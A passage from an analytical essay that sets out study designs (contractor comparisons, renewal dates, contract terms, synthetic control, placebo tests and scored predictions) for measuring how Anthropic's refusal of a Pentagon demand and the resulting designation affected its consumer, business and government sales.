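The main problem with comparing contractors to similar firms is that the dispute affected both groups. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) described customers outside defense working out what the designation meant for them. According to AllMind, Anthropic told the court that the dispute had disrupted roughly $180 million of negotiations with financial institutions. If the dispute led contractors to cut their spending by 20% and similar firms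 to cut theirs by 5%, the comparison would find a loss of 15 percentage points and miss the rest.

The same subtraction removes any gain that both groups share. If ordinary firms liked the refusal and spent 5% more, the result for contractors would look worse, even though Anthropic was better off. So this design mostly measures the extra damage from the designation, and it can't show what the typical business customer thought of the refusal.

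Renewal dates could help with that. Firms that signed one-year contracts in early February 2025 had to decide whether to renew just before the refusal, and those that signed in mid-March had to decide just after it. They chose those dates before anyone knew there would be a dispute, so the two groups should be alike in most other ways. Anthropic has the records. Suppose 5,000 firms had annual contracts and 90% normally renewed. About 385 would come up for renewal in four weeks, and comparing the four weeks before the refusal with the four weeks after would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The test would therefore detect a large reaction but miss a small one. It also leaves out the many customers who pay by usage and have no renewal date.

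### Governments: compare contracts with and without the term

For government buyers, the natural comparison is between contracts that contain an all-lawful-purposes term and similar contracts that don't. Contract wording has varied enough to allow this. According to Alpha Node's blog post *When Claude Told the Pentagon "No"* (2026), Hegseth's January order gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt the term, a period that would end in early July. A study could compare offices that added it in February with offices that waited until June.

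Civilian contracts took a different course. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a standard clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the agency had pulled back from that wording by June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that officials could use the new policy immediately, but *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave 19 October as the date it took effect. A researcher should therefore classify each contract by its text, not its date.

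A study can compare which suppliers bid, which win and at what price. USAspending lists winners, dates and amounts, but agencies hold the full contracts, and getting them may require freedom-of-information requests. Agencies also buy much of their software through resellers, so the AI company may not be named as the winner. The amounts can be useless too, since Anthropic charged agencies $1 under the GSA's August 2025 agreement.

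The worst problem is that officials do not choose contract terms at random. An office that insists on the term may be the one that wants to do what a supplier forbids. Politics also affects both a contract's wording and who wins it. Since March, the designation has kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon work whatever a contract's wording, so later Pentagon awards can't isolate the term's effect on Anthropic. The test needs to use earlier contracts, civilian agencies' contracts, or other suppliers that set their own limits. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before, so there is no earlier case to compare.

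There are also few awards to study. With 20 contracts of each kind and a win rate of around half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 31 percentage points, so only a very large effect would show up. State governments, which buy under their own rules, and allied countries could add cases.

### What would count as an answer

Researchers should set the study's criteria, including the smallest effect that would matter, before anyone looks at the results. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

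| Customers | What to measure | Asset | Liability | No effect that matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer | Paying subscribers after 12 months, compared with an estimate for the same company without the commitment | More than 2% higher | More than 2% lower | Within 2% |
| Business | Growth in contractors' spending after 12 months, minus growth at similar firms | More than 5 points higher | More than 5 points lower | Within 5 points |
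| Government | Win rate of suppliers with their own limits, minus that of similar suppliers without them | More than 10 points higher | More than 10 points lower | Within 10 points |

To answer the question, the whole margin of error has to fall inside one column. An estimate of +3% with a margin of 6 points either way fits all three answers for consumers. Journalists and researchers often mistakenly report such a result as "no effect".

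For governments, the study should calculate the difference separately for contracts with and without the term. Suppliers with limits might win more often where the buyer doesn't demand the term but lose nearly always where it does, which would make the commitment an asset with one kind of agency and a liability with another. For businesses, a negative result among contractors would count as a liability for that group only, because the comparison firms could have reacted in either direction.

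### Building a comparison for Claude

Contractors can be compared with similar firms, but no single product is similar enough to Claude as a whole. In such cases, synthetic control builds an artificial comparison from several real companies or products, with weights chosen so that the mixture closely tracked the affected one before the event. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For example, a mixture of 70% Gemini and 30% Grok might have followed Claude's growth through 2025. If Claude then grew 25% in the month after the refusal and the mixture grew 10%, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points.

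Conway and Boxell used a version of this method that allows a constant gap between the company and its mixture. They had thousands of companies to draw on for the mixture, and they chose some of the method's settings by checking how well it forecast a year of sales before the stance.

AI offers far fewer products to compare. Similarweb's study, which Rijo describes, covers the websites of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Perplexity. Its monthly data begin in September 2023, giving 29 months before the refusal. But Claude grew faster than the other five in the year to August 2026. A weighted average can't grow faster than its fastest member, so if Claude was already outpacing the others before the refusal, any weighted average of them would lag behind it. The estimated effect of the refusal would then include growth that would have happened anyway.

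ChatGPT, one of the comparison products, lost some users because of the same dispute, so a mixture that includes it falls too low and makes Claude's gain look too large. Leaving ChatGPT out would solve this. Conway and Boxell left out each company's closest competitors, although their results hardly changed when they put them back. With only five products to choose from, however, dropping the largest is a bigger loss than it was for them. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* also found that rivals tend to grow when one of them has a major launch.

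*The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps the affected rivals and corrects for the effect on them. Let a be the true effect on Claude and b the true effect on ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT has a weight of 0.5 in the artificial Claude, and Claude has a weight of 0.2 in an artificial ChatGPT. Then the gaps that a researcher measures are

Claude's gap = a − 0.5b

ChatGPT's gap = b − 0.2a.

If the measured gaps are +12 and −6 points, then a = 10 and b = −4. The uncorrected method would overstate both effects by 2 points. The correction works only if the researcher knows which rivals the dispute affected and at least one rival was unaffected.

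### Placebo dates and placebo products

An estimate of 15 points means little if the method often produces estimates that large when nothing has happened. To check this, the researcher runs a placebo test, repeating the calculation as if the event had happened on another date or to another product. If few of these fake events produce an estimate as large as the real event did, chance is a less likely explanation.

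With placebo products, the number of rivals limits how strong the evidence can be. If Claude is compared with five rivals, its effect would be the largest of the six by luck one time in six, or 17%. Reaching the usual 5% standard would take at least 19 rivals. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviewed 31 papers that used the method and found that very small datasets are common.

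The test also assumes that Claude's random swings could have happened to any of the products compared, which *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023) describes as a symmetry restriction. The assumption is doubtful here, because a small, fast-growing product probably has larger percentage swings than ChatGPT. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* treats placebo runs as a transparent diagnostic without guaranteeing their exact error rate, which seems the right approach for AI products too.

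Placebo dates work well for testing the surge in the first days, which matters least to the business. With two years of weekly data, a researcher can compare the weekend of the refusal with about 100 others. The history is too short for a proper test of an effect that lasts 90 days. Similarweb's 29 months contain only nine separate 90-day periods for comparison, so the lowest possible p-value is one in ten.

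Model releases should also serve as placebo dates, because they show how far opinion and sales move without any dispute. However, other events usually overlap with them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts before and after releases. After Claude 4.1, the share of posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points. But Anthropic acknowledged a bug in those weeks and had also announced new weekly usage limits, so the comparison combined the effects of the release, the bug and the limits.

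### One company, one event

Even a perfect estimate for February 2026 would not answer the general question. Anthropic refused, Trump attacked the company and OpenAI signed its own deal, all within about two days, so the estimate would measure their combined effect. No statistical method can separate those causes when they occurred together only once. Conway and Boxell could estimate an average because they had data on more than 100 stances by many companies.

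Averaging over more events would make the estimate much more precise. If a single estimate has a margin of error of 15 points, the average of ten independent ones has a margin of about 5. The events would have to involve different companies, presidents and kinds of commitment, or the estimates would mostly reflect the same chance circumstances.

Such disputes may become harder to observe. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Researchers would then see only the disputes that became too big to keep private. Those disputes probably provoke the strongest reactions on both sides, so averaging them would exaggerate the effect of an ordinary refusal.

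### Writing predictions down first

Analysts can explain almost any sales pattern with almost any theory after the fact. They could attribute growth after the refusal to customers rewarding safety or to the quality of Claude Code. Before the next event, they should therefore write down what they expect, with a date, a data source, a comparison group and a probability. The two main explanations lead to different predictions.

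| Next event | If the commitment drives sales | If product quality drives sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company refuses a government demand | Its new subscriptions are still above the comparison after 90 days, mostly among people who favor limits | They return to the comparison's level within 90 days |
| A rival releases a better model | Claude customers who joined in March 2026 leave less often than other customers with similar use | They leave at the same rate |
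| A company weakens a well-known commitment | Its sales fall relative to rivals before any new release | Its sales change only with the next release |

The second row is the most practical to test because strong rival models arrive every few months, so nobody has to wait for a dispute. It tests whether customers who came because of a principle stay because of it. The weakness of the third row is that most customers may never hear that the company changed its policy. A prediction about it should specify how many customers have to know about the change.

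Scoring predictions makes it harder to claim success afterward. The Brier score, a common rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores over a few dozen predictions would show whether people who expect customers to reward safety forecast sales better than people who watch only model quality.

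In its court evidence, Anthropic forecast that the government's full set of measures would cut the company's revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50–100%. The courts blocked the broadest measures, so that forecast can't be tested as stated. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the narrower designation in force, and analysts could predict now how it will affect contractors' renewals by September 2027. They could also predict what will happen if the full court reverses the ruling. If spending recovered soon after a reversal, that would be good evidence that the designation had reduced it.

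### What public data already allow

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses any of the three designs to examine the refusal, but researchers could already run rough versions of two of them with free data.

Ramp lets anyone download its index, and Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced filters by state, sector, size and funding. A researcher could compare Claude's growth in Virginia, which has many defense contractors, with its growth in states that have few. The effect would be small, and ordinary variation could hide it. If contractors were 10% of Virginia's firms, 30% of them used Claude and half of those stopped, adoption in the state would fall by 1.5 points. Ramp also changed its method in mid-2026 and has kept adding firms to its sample, so the researcher would need figures calculated the same way throughout, preferably for a fixed set of firms.

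For government customers, anyone can read the published drafts of the GSA clause and use USAspending to count direct awards to AI companies before and after a change in the rules. The count would miss some purchases made through resellers or under classified contracts.

The consumer test depends on private records. Researchers could measure exposure to the news with Google's free data on searches by region, but they would have to get the number of paying customers in each place from a card company, a data firm or Anthropic. YipitData came closest with its panel of ChatGPT subscribers, which followed the same people through the dispute, but it didn't compare those who had heard of the refusal with those who hadn't. Egan and colleagues probably have the best outside data for the test. Their paper focuses on competition and on switching around model releases, but the same records could show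 whether more customers switched at the end of February than around a typical release.

Contract renewals will soon provide a useful test of how the refusal affected business. About 77% of the one-year contracts that firms had signed before the refusal should have come up for renewal by 5 December 2026, and the rest will by the end of February 2027. Anthropic will then know how many of its contractors and other customers renewed. As a listed company, it will be reporting its revenue every quarter, but it doesn't have to publish renewals by type of customer.
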